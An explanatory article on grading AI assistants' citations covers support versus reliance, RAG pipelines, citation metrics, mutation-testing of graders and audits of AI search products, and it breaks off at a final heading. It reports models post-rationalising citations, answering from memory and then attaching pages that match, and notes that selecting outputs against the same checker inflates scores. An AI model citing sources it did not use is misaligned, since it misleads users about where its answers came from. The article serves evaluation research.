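# Grading whether an AI assistant's answer rests on the sources it cites

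## What it means for an answer to rest on its sources

An AI assistant's answer rests on a source only when the source both supports the claim and helped to produce it. The assistant is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Companies connect the model to search engines, document stores and other software so that it can look things up before it answers and cite the pages it finds. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another language model, scores the answers. The grader can check whether a cited page supports an answer by reading the page, but it is harder to check whether the answer came from that page.

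### From question to citation

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which one component fetches passages that match the question and the model then writes an answer with those passages in its input. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) describe one such pipeline in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, a keyword search picked out 30 chunks, a second program re-ranked them, and the top five went to Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for RAG. Command-R+ predicted which of the five were relevant and which it should cite, then wrote a complete answer without citations, and finally wrote the answer again with citations.

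Other assistants choose when to search. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request such as a search query or a web address. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) list as early examples Google's LaMDA, which learned to call an information retrieval system and use the results, and OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a text-only browser that searched through Microsoft's Bing. The logged sequence of messages, calls and results is the assistant's trace.

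A system can choose its citations before, during or after writing the answer. Some designs have the model pick its evidence first and then write from it, and many instruct the model to cite as it writes. In the crudest design, the model answers without any documents, and a later search finds pages to cite. Even when the model had documents while writing, its citations can come from a second, independent search. Wallat and colleagues regard all citations added afterwards as unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

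In all of these designs, the model can still draw on its memory, the many facts it learned in training and can state without a document. Papers call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When a question comes with five passages, memory and passages feed into the same computation, and the answer may come from either or both.

### One answer, several histories

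Suppose someone asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. The assistant answers 1937 and cites a page that gives the year as 1937. The answer is correct (the bridge opened on May 27, 1937), and anyone who follows the link will find it confirmed. At least three processes could have produced that output:

- The assistant opened the page, found the date there and reported it.
- It produced 1937 from memory, then went through the search results for a page that agreed.
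- It never opened the page. The year came from memory, and a title and link in a list of search results were enough to build a citation.

Because the user gets the same sentence and the same link in each case, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses the model's internal computation to tell the cases apart.

An answer may be true, its cited source may support it, and the assistant may have relied on that source. Any two of these can hold without the third. A source supports a claim if it states or entails the claim, and the assistant relied on the source if the source helped cause the assistant to make the claim.

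| What the assistant did | True | Support | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 1937 on the page and reported it | yes | yes | yes |
| Answered 1937 from memory and attached a page that gives 1937 | yes | yes | no |
| Read only that construction ended in April 1937, guessed that the bridge opened the same year, and cited that page | yes | no | yes |
| Read a page that wrongly gives 1936 and reported 1936 | no | yes | yes |
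| Answered 1937 from memory and attached a page that gives only the bridge's length | yes | no | no |

Terms vary between papers. Many call support "citation correctness", and some call a citation "faithful" when it has both support and reliance. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing evidence in generated answers, separately scores whether the answer matches a reference answer, whether the titles of the cited documents match the expected titles, and whether removing a document changes the answer or the citations. These scores roughly correspond to the three questions, but matching titles only approximates support, because an assistant can cite the expected article for a claim that the article contradicts.

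Wallat and colleagues give the fullest definition of a faithful citation. A citation is faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document has a causal effect on the claim. They also distinguish the claim from the words that carry the citation marker. In the bridge example, the claim is that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, but the marked words might be just "1937", which also appears on many unrelated pages.

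The causal condition is the difficult one. If the assistant both remembers 1937 and reads it on the page, either would have been enough, so removing the page would not change the answer. The page may still have contributed to it. The definition allows for this. When someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, Wallat and colleagues expect a faithful model to change either its statement or how it reached it, for instance by using other evidence or memory. On their account, an unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the original citation was unfaithful.

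### Berlin and Bonn

The same researchers illustrate the possibilities with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The correct answer, Berlin, is stored in the model's memory, and the model gives that answer with a citation in all four of their scenarios. The scenarios differ in how the model arrived at the answer and which document it cites.

In the ideal scenario, the model retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another noting that Bonn no longer is. It uses the document about Berlin to answer and cites it. In the "citing related context" scenario, the model retrieves the same documents but cites one that it used while generating the answer and that does not contain the statement, which here must be the note on Bonn. In the correct but unfaithful scenario, the model answers from memory and then cites the document about Berlin because it matches the answer. In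 the incorrect citation scenario, the model retrieves a different pair of documents, one of which gives Bonn as the capital. The model still answers Berlin, but the document it cites does not support that answer.

A grader that checks only whether the cited document supports the claim accepts both the ideal citation and the correct but unfaithful one, where the assistant didn't use the document. It rejects the citation of related context, even though the assistant did use that document.

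Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for the process behind correct but unfaithful citations. The model produces an answer from memory, without using the documents, and then searches them for something to cite. It may search only for matching words. In one of their examples, which adds a document about Berlin's nightlife, a model that searches this way might cite that document too, and the citation would be both post-rationalised and wrong. A model could make the same mistake with a page that mentions 1937 only as the year when work on the bridge ended. Checking whether the source supports the claim will catch such errors, but it cannot catch a post-rationalised citation that does support a claim the assistant produced from memory. Based on an experiment with Command-R+, Wallat and colleagues put the rate of post-rationalisation as high as 57% in one condition.

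For the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters tested in *Cited but Unused* (2026), the presence of a citation was almost no help in telling whether a claim came from the supplied passages or from memory. The study replaced the answer in every passage that contained it, so a model that still gave the original value had to be drawing on memory. Between 89% and 100% of these remembered claims carried a citation, within a few points of the rate for claims taken from the passages. The evidence is limited to 35 to 70 remembered claims per model, and the models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

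### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Worledge and colleagues had already drawn a related distinction in 2023, when they compared two research fields that both use the word "attribution". Corroborative attribution pairs a claim with a source that supports it, because the source contains the same words, a valid paraphrase, or something that implies the claim. The same source would corroborate the claim whichever model wrote it.

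Contributive attribution pairs an output with the training documents that influenced it. A counterfactual test compares the model with one trained on everything except document *s*. In one version of the definition, *s* contributed to a claim if the model trained without *s* gives an output that no longer corroborates the claim. For example, suppose the original model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without *s* answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", then *s* contributed. If it answers 3,475,000 metres, *s* did not contribute, because the content is the same.

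Support is the same as corroborative attribution. Reliance resembles contributive attribution, but it concerns a page that the assistant retrieves while answering, whereas the formal definition that Worledge and colleagues give covers only training sources. The experiment takes much less computation for a retrieved page, since a researcher can run the question again without the page instead of training a new model. However, an assistant that answers 1937 from memory may have learned the year during training from an older copy of the page it now cites. The old copy may then have contributed to the answer even though the assistant did not rely on the current page.

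### Why the route matters when the answer is right

For the single answer "1937", it matters little whether the assistant used the page or its memory, because a bridge's opening date does not change. But the toll can change, and since July 1, 2026, it has been $10.25 with a FasTrak account and $10.50 by licence plate. An assistant that habitually answers from memory and then attaches a page will give whatever toll was current when its training text was written, perhaps with a link to the page that has the new one. The user could not have detected this habit from the answer about 1937.

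Sources that depart from common belief raise the same difficulty. People consult a court ruling or a new drug trial partly because it may contradict what most texts repeat, but an answer from the assistant's memory will tend to follow the common version. Wallat and colleagues are particularly concerned with legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and a reader may struggle to check the claim unaided. Such a reader would like to judge the answer by the credibility of the source, which works only if the assistant used that source. The origin of a wrong answer also affects how to fix it, since correcting the cited page helps only if the error came from there.

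However, a user who opens every link needs only for the cited pages to support the answer, whether or not the assistant used them. A model that compares a page with its memory may also catch an error on the page. Wallat and colleagues would let models keep using memory, but propose that a model answering from memory leave out the citation or list "model memory" as a source.

### Mutation testing

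Some methods for studying reliance and for checking graders resemble mutation testing, a software engineering technique that measures how good a program's tests are. When a program passes every test, the program may be good or the tests may be weak. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces mutation testing to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971.

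The tester first makes sure that the original program passes its tests. A tool then produces many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change. Suppose the program admits a user when the name and the password are both right, and in one mutant "or" replaces "and". A test with the right name and the right password gives the same result on both versions, so the mutant survives if no other test in the set distinguishes them. A test with the right name and a wrong password kills the mutant, because the original refuses the user and the mutant admits them. A surviving mutant often points to a kind of error that the tests would miss, and the tester can then write a new test for it.

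Some mutants survive every possible test because the change makes no difference to what the program does. A changed line that never runs is a simple case. Programmers call these equivalent mutants, and no automatic method can find all of them, since the question whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable in general. The mutation score leaves them out of the count:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

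Testers usually don't know how many mutants are equivalent, so they mostly compute the score as if none were, a practice that *Sentinel* (2021) describes. This lowers the score. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 81, the true score is 81/90, or 90%, but the tester reports 81%.

Jia and Harman set out two assumptions that must hold for small changes to stand in for real mistakes: competent programmers write code that is close to correct, and tests that catch simple errors also catch most complex ones. The software engineer Jeff Offutt found good support for the second assumption. In his experiments, tests that caught the programs with one deliberate change also caught over 99% of those with two or three. That result is about code, though, and a grader that notices one wrong year might still miss a paragraph that misleads by leaving something out.

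One way to use planted errors in judging cited answers is to test the assistant. A researcher changes 1937 to 1936 in the evidence, either on the page or in what a search tool returns, and checks which year the assistant reports. An assistant that reports 1936 has relied on the evidence but told the user something false. An assistant that reports 1937 may have noticed the error, or may never have looked at the evidence. The test therefore only loosely resembles mutation testing, because no outcome clearly counts as a "kill", meaning that the planted error was caught.

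A researcher can also insert an error into a finished answer or a trace and check whether the grader detects it. This is exactly analogous to mutation testing in software, with the correct answer as the original program, the altered copy as the mutant, and the grader as the test set. The grader kills the mutant if it accepts the original and rejects the copy. For example, if the researcher changes 1937 to 1936 in the answer but leaves the cited page alone, any grader that checks support should reject the altered answer.

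*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) follows this pattern with traces of medical tasks. Each mutant is a correct trace with one clinical error added to one step, such as a dose ten times too large. In 60 of the mutants, the error was a valid medical code for the wrong test, drug or referral, and the final answer never changed. To a grader that reads only final answers, these mutants are equivalent to the correct traces, however dangerous the error. The study also has 60 controls with harmless edits, such as an extra zero at the end of a decimal, to check that a grader responds to clinical errors and not to any change.

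Whether a changed passage or diagram is equivalent to the original is a matter of judgement. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applied mutation testing to a language model that grades software design diagrams. It kept some mutants that may have been no worse than the originals, so its figures may understate how well a competent judge does. Changing "opened in 1937" to "opened to traffic in 1937" would produce such a mutant, and a grader that accepted it would not have missed an error.

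## Checking whether the cited source says what the answer says

To check support, a grader needs only the answer and the pages it cites. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Fetch the passage that each claim cites.
3. Decide whether the passage entails the claim, that is, whether someone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.
4. Add up the verdicts.

The result depends on how the grader divides the answer into claims and on the length of the cited passage. For example, an answer might say "The bridge opened in 1937 and cost $35 million" and cite a page that gives only the year. The sentence fails if the grader counts it as one claim, but half of it passes if the grader splits it in two. A whole web page is more likely to contain the fact than a single paragraph, but it gives the reader more to search through.

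### "According to the source"

The usual standard for the third step is "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A sentence *s* meets the standard if the system supplies a source *P* with it and an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

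Sentences in a conversation often make sense only in context, so the grader first has to write out the full meaning. In the paper's running example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The grader then tests the sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release but not his age. The sentence still passes because a reader can work out his age from them. A sentence whose meaning is unclear fails before anyone looks at the source.

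Annotators judged each output as a whole and failed it for even one unsupported detail or misleading phrase. However, the standard does not require the source to be correct, so a false answer can meet it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two years later, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the check. Its benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions. The sources are 100-word passages, and each sentence of an answer normally counts as one claim. An entailment classifier called TRUE makes the decision in step three. TRUE is an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on pairs of texts. It outputs 1 if the first text entails the second and 0 otherwise.

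Write φ(*P*, *s*) for that output, and *C* for all the passages that sentence *s* cites, joined together. Then:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *s* has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and citation *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

A citation *c* is irrelevant to a sentence *s* if it does not entail the sentence by itself (φ(*c*, *s*) = 0) but the other citations together do (φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1). The answer's citation recall is the average recall of its sentences, and its citation precision is the average precision of its citations.

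Here is an invented answer with four sentences and five citations, A to E:

| Sentence | What the cited passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the Golden Gate Bridge began in January 1933, and the bridge opened in May 1937. | A: the start date. B: the opening date. | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| Its main span is 4,200 feet long and its towers are 746 feet high. | C: both figures. D: the span only. | 1 | C: 1, D: 0 |
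| Joseph Strauss was the chief engineer. | E: the colour of the paint. | 0 | E: 0 |
| It had the longest main span in the world until 1964. | No citation. | 0 | none to score |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. Neither A nor B alone entails the first sentence, but removing either one leaves it unsupported, so both count as precise. D gets 0 because C already supports the whole sentence. All four sentences are true, but that doesn't affect either score.

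Failing D is harsh, since a reader may want a second source for the length of the span. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula wrongly penalises some citations that support part of a sentence, because the classifier cannot recognise partial support. Their human raters did count a partially supporting citation, provided that the sentence as a whole was fully supported. Under that rule, D would pass and precision would be 80%.

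On ALCE's ambiguous factual questions, the 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 73.6% on citation recall and 72.5% on citation precision when it wrote from five retrieved passages. On "how" and "why" questions from the forum Reddit, it scored about 50% on both. A much simpler system that copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result scored 98.7% on both measures, but it gave only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with ChatGPT's 40.4%. Citation support and correctness therefore need separate scores.

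### People, classifiers and judges

Researchers measure other checkers against human annotators, but the annotators don't always agree with each other. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, five trained annotators judged whether the source supported each output. Any two of them gave the same verdict 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Agreement with two experts on a small sample was lower, at 0.54 for answers in a conversation and 0.61 for news summaries. The annotators were more lenient than the experts. For example, they accepted a passage about "Mayer" as support for a claim about John Mayer, while the experts considered the identity uncertain. Human checking is also slow, and even practiced annotators needed an average of 73 seconds for a conversational answer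 and over four minutes for a news summary.

An entailment classifier is much faster. In ALCE, the classifier TRUE agreed with human judges on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. Its main weakness was again in detecting partial support, and human judges accepted about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant.

The classifier and the human raters agreed much more closely on averages than on single verdicts. On the factual questions, in the sample that both rated, ChatGPT's recall was 75.3% by the classifier's verdicts and 74.7% by people's, because errors in the two directions largely cancelled out. The errors stop cancelling out when a system uses the checker to choose its output. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. Recall rose by 8.6 points as measured by the classifier, but by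 only 4.6 as measured by people. So a developer who tunes an assistant against a checker needs a different checker, or people, to measure the improvement.

The third kind of checker is a general language model prompted to judge whether the source supports the claim. *CiteVerifier* (Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki, 2025) compared such judges with classifiers on the same citations. The researchers took 100 correct answers, wrote a plausible false version of each, and also tested the effect of removing, replacing and adding cited documents. When the checker read all the documents for a sentence together, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 87.7% of the time and TRUE 85.7%. The researchers had used TRUE to select the correct answers, which may have raised its score. On a Polish translation of the same data, GPT-4o fell to 83.9% and TRUE, which is trained for English, to 75.8%.

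A single accuracy figure can hide a judge's bias toward accepting or rejecting citations. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, accepted 97% of the citations it should have accepted but rejected only 55% of those it should have rejected. An assistant graded by this model would look much better than it is. Researchers test judges for this kind of leniency by planting errors in finished answers.

### Why partial support is hard to score

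*A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares seven automatic checkers with human labels of full, partial or no support on 12,681 statement-citation pairs. In one pair, the statement is that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, which lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page supports the claim about humidity but not the one about location, and three of the checkers gave the pair inconsistent scores.

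The best checkers separated full support from no support fairly well but had trouble with the cases in between. No checker came first on every measure, but AutoAIS, which uses the same kind of entailment classifier as ALCE, had the highest linear correlation with the human labels, at 0.60.

This is difficult partly because the classifiers were trained to answer yes or no, and partly because the right score is unclear. The half of the Macquarie Island sentence missing from the page is an aside that few readers would check. If the page had instead confirmed the location and left out the humidity, it would still support half of the statement, but the citation would be useless for the user's question. Zhang and colleagues had to assign numbers to the three labels to compute a correlation, and they describe their choice as arbitrary.

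A grader can avoid the problem by splitting the sentence into smaller claims, but then the score depends on how the sentence is split. The grader can also check each document separately, asking only whether it supports some part of the sentence. Wojtasik and colleagues found that general language models can do this reasonably well. However, this method doesn't test whether the citations together support the whole sentence, so it may miss a claim that has no source.

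### Pointing to the exact place

Even when a citation to a 40-page PDF is correct, the reader may have to search for the evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can cite the exact paragraph, table or figure. The benchmark has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, from seven fields that include finance, law and medicine. The documents average 40.6 pages, and almost half of the questions come with more than one document. The model sees the pages and must answer the question, then give a page number and the coordinates of a box around each piece of evidence.

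Language models wrote the questions and marked the evidence. The researchers then discarded any question that Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the documents. They masked one paragraph, table or figure at a time and counted the hidden piece as crucial if a strong model could no longer answer. Human experts audited 200 of the results and rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

Qwen3-VL-235B also acts as the judge. It scores the answer from 0 to 5 and, separately, how well the cited regions support the answer. A program computes the location recall, the share of crucial pieces that the model found. A box counts as a match if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. A question passes the strict test if

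answer ≥ 4, and either support ≥ 4 or location recall ≥ 0.6

The support score gives credit to a model that cites good evidence from a place the benchmark did not mark. Ma and colleagues tested 20 models, among them these five:

| Model | Answer score (average, out of 100) | Questions passing the strict test | Crucial pages found | Crucial pieces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 86.1 | 76.0% | 87.9% | 66.0% |
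| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Google) | 84.5 | 65.4% | 91.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 87.1 | 59.0% | 83.4% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Alibaba) | 72.3 | 22.5% | 57.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba) | 85.9 | 17.5% | 49.9% | 7.7% |

GPT-5.4 had the best answers of all 20 models but passed the strict test on only 59.0% of the questions. One question was what a contractor would charge per hour in each of five optional extension years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting with $170 for the technical lead, but put its box around a different price table, where the first rate was $145. A reader who followed that citation would conclude that the correct answer was wrong.

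GPT-5.4's 87.1 is the average of the judge's scores, multiplied by 20, while its 59.0 is the percentage of questions that passed the strict test. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 cited the wrong place for 28% of the questions. An answer that scores 3 out of 5 adds to the average but fails the strict test even if it cites the right place.

Across the models, 35% to 52% of the failures were good answers that cited the wrong page or the wrong part of a page. Another 1% to 5% were good answers with an imprecise box, and the rest were answers that scored below 4. If GPT-5.4 falls within the 35% to 52% range, it gave a good answer but cited the wrong place for about 14% to 21% of all questions. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), a follow-up on the same benchmark, measures this directly by reporting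 the share of answers scoring at least 4 that fail the strict test.

Google's models received the original PDFs and GPT-5.4 received full-size page images, but most of the open models, which anyone can download, received smaller images. When the researchers halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, but its pass rate fell from 22.5% to 11.8%. Image quality may therefore explain some of the gap between the closed and open models. The judge's average scores differed from those of human experts by at most 0.16 points out of 5 on a sample of 200. This is better evidence for the averages than for the pass rates, which depend on whether each score reaches 4.

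Citing the wrong location is also only weak evidence that the model answered from memory. Ten hourly rates from one contract are hard to guess, so GPT-5.4 more likely read the right table and then cited the wrong one. Memory may have helped on other questions, since the PDFs are public and the researchers used only one model to screen out common knowledge.

### Right answers with incomplete citations

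Text benchmarks also have the problem of mixing wrong answers and wrong citations in one score. If an answer is false and no document supports it, no citation can be correct, so a low citation score only reflects the bad answer. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, call this response failure. They use "citation failure" only for a valid answer whose citations do not cover all the evidence.

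Their example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The answer "1960" is a response failure. The answer "28 March 2004" is a success if it cites both documents. If it cites only the report of the coup, it is a citation failure, because the reader cannot confirm from that report that Kinshasa is the capital.

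Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark from questions with known answers and known evidence. Each question comes with about 20 documents, which include the evidence and irrelevant documents. They score recall only on correctly answered questions and count only a limited number of citations, so a model gains nothing by citing everything. Because the evidence is known, they don't need an automatic checker. They cite earlier work in which the accuracy of such checkers fell to about 50% in complex cases.

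The test covered 18 models. When one document was enough, nearly all models with at least 3 billion parameters cited it over 95% of the time. Questions that needed a chain of two to four facts were harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 68.6% of them correctly, and it cited 87.0% of the necessary documents for those, compared with 80.2% for all the questions. The difference was larger for Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, which cited 76.1% of the necessary documents when it answered correctly and 62.5% overall. A grader who did not separate wrong answers from missing citations would have blamed this model's citations for some of its wrong answers.

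In the Kinshasa example, the model may well have learned the capital in training and used only the report of the coup. In that case, citing the report alone would accurately show what the model relied on. The benchmark still counts the citation as incomplete, which is reasonable for its purpose because a reader who doesn't know the capital needs the other document.

### Citations chosen after the answer

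A support check compares only the claim and the passage, so it cannot detect a post-rationalised citation (one found after the answer was written) if the passage supports the claim. Suppose an assistant answers from memory, searches for pages, runs an entailment classifier on each one and cites only those that pass. If the grader uses the same classifier, every citation will pass. If the assistant also deletes the sentences for which it found no support, citation recall will be 100%.

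Real systems that add citations afterwards do worse than this when their search is poor. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without any documents, then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. On the factual questions, citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT had the passages while writing. The answers were almost as correct, at 38.3% against 40.4%. When the researchers read the outputs, they found many correct statements that resembled none of the retrieved passages, so the low recall reflects the failure to find supporting passages. A better search would raise the score, but ChatGPT would still have written the answers without using the documents.

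A model trained to add citations to finished answers can cite as well as the model that wrote the answers. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B wrote answers with citations. A much smaller model then received the answers without the citations and added its own. On ALCE, the combined score for recall and precision was 59.7 for the original citations and 59.8 for the new ones. The new citations scored as well even though the smaller model had not written the answers and so could not report what Llama had used.

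An answer can pass a check against a document that the model never received. Rashkin and colleagues trained versions of T5, a Google language model, to answer questions from the conversation alone. Annotators then compared the answers with a document that contained the right information. They judged 22% to 25% of the answers they could interpret to be attributable to the document, compared with 87% to 88% of those from versions that had received the document. In another experiment, which replaced facts in the sources, entailment checks were no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from memory.

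The check is still useful to a reader who only wants to verify the claim. It needs no access to the assistant's searches or reasoning, so it is practical for auditing public products. It also catches errors that can do real damage, such as the citation to the wrong price table.

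## Audits of assistants in public use

Researchers outside the AI companies can check the citations in a released product by asking it a question, saving the answer and comparing it with the linked sources. In an early study of this kind, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), people checked the answers of four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Later audits cover newer products, but they use different questions and count failures differently.

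### News articles and news questions

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could trace a passage to the article it came from. Its researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. The task would have been easy with an ordinary search engine, because the researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results.

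The researchers marked the responses by hand and published the results in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok-3. They were generally bad at declining to answer, and the paid tools gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. The test measured whether a tool could correctly identify a known article, not whether cited pages support the claims in an ordinary answer.

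*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences, and one was "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Each broadcaster added a request to use its own reporting where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated each of the 2,709 answers as a whole for accuracy, sourcing, context and two other criteria. On each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues.

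The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and a significant sourcing issue in 31%. Gemini had sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall sourcing figure would have been about 18%. A sourcing issue could be a link to a page that lacked the information, an answer with no sources, or a statement about sources that nobody could verify, so the 31% is not the share of claims that lack support. The journalists also had an interest in the result, since the assistants use their employers' reporting and may draw readers away from it.

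The BBC's journalists had found significant issues in 51% of answers in a smaller round published in February 2025. The BBC's own share fell to 37% in the second round. The EBU had not replaced the joint figures by July 2026, when it quoted them again at a United Nations side event (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

### Research reports and medical answers

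In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" modes, which read many pages and write a long report. They used browser scripts to put 303 questions to nine products and modes, with results as of August 27, 2025. Of the questions, 168 were debate questions that favoured one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

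For each answer, the researchers built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. A statement counts as unsupported if no listed source, cited or not, supports it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a source supporting the statement. The two measures can differ because an assistant can find good sources but cite them for the wrong statements. In the researchers' example, one of six relevant statements has no support in any listed source, so 17% are unsupported. Only four of the seven citations point to a supporting source, so citation accuracy is 57%.

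| Product and mode | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The exact figures may be unreliable. GPT-5 made the roughly 80,000 decisions about whether a source supported a claim, including those on its own answers. On a sample of 100, its decisions correlated with people's at 0.62, which the researchers call moderate. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten percentage points below the figure in the results table.

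Perplexity's two figures, 58% of citations accurate and 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported, are hard to reconcile. Its average report had 30 statements and about six citations, so three or four citations led to a source that supported the statement. But only about seven of the 30 statements counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, four out of five reports would contain no supported relevant statements. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant, even though the judge was told that sentences with citations are almost always relevant. Averaging over reports of very different lengths might explain part of this. The gap between GPT-5's research mode and the others is large enough to take seriously, but the 97.5% figure is unreliable.

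*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an automated checker for answers to medical questions. The researchers put 800 questions to seven language models and used SourceCheckup to check whether the source supported the statement in about 58,000 pairs. Doctors independently assessed some of the results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

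### One claim in nine

The largest of these audits concerns Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches on trending topics from March 13 to April 21, 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them, with a median of eight links. The researchers saved the overviews and the text of the linked pages. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 checkable claims and compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited.

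| Verdict | Share of claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page states the claim. |
| Vague | 4.4% | The pages support it only in broader terms. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages disagree with each other. |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts it. |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page mentions it. |

The last three add up to 11.0% of claims. WashU (2026), a summary from the researchers' university, calls this an "error rate", but a claim missing from the cited pages may still be true.

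Xu and colleagues treat the figure as an upper limit. They could not collect posts and videos from sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, so a claim that came from one of them could look unsupported. The rate would fall to about 5.3% if these sites supported every omitted or contradicted claim in the overviews that cite them. Weather claims could also look unsupported, because the overviews took temperatures from a live data feed and the numbers had changed by the time the researchers saved the cited page, often hours or days later. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, only 48% of the claims passed.

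The checker's own mistakes, by contrast, could make the reported rate too low. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 from each category, and found two that were too lenient, including one of the 20 "clear" verdicts. Twenty verdicts are too few to reliably estimate the error rate in a category that holds 85% of all claims. If 5% of the "clear" claims actually had no support, the overall rate would rise by about four points.

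A different test of the same product, Google's AI Overviews, gave a much higher figure. Oumi, an AI company, ran 4,326 searches for the *New York Times*, using questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be difficult. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives results for October, when the model was Gemini 2, and February, when it was Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi's checker was also a language model, which can make mistakes.

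### Dead links, missing claims and poor sources

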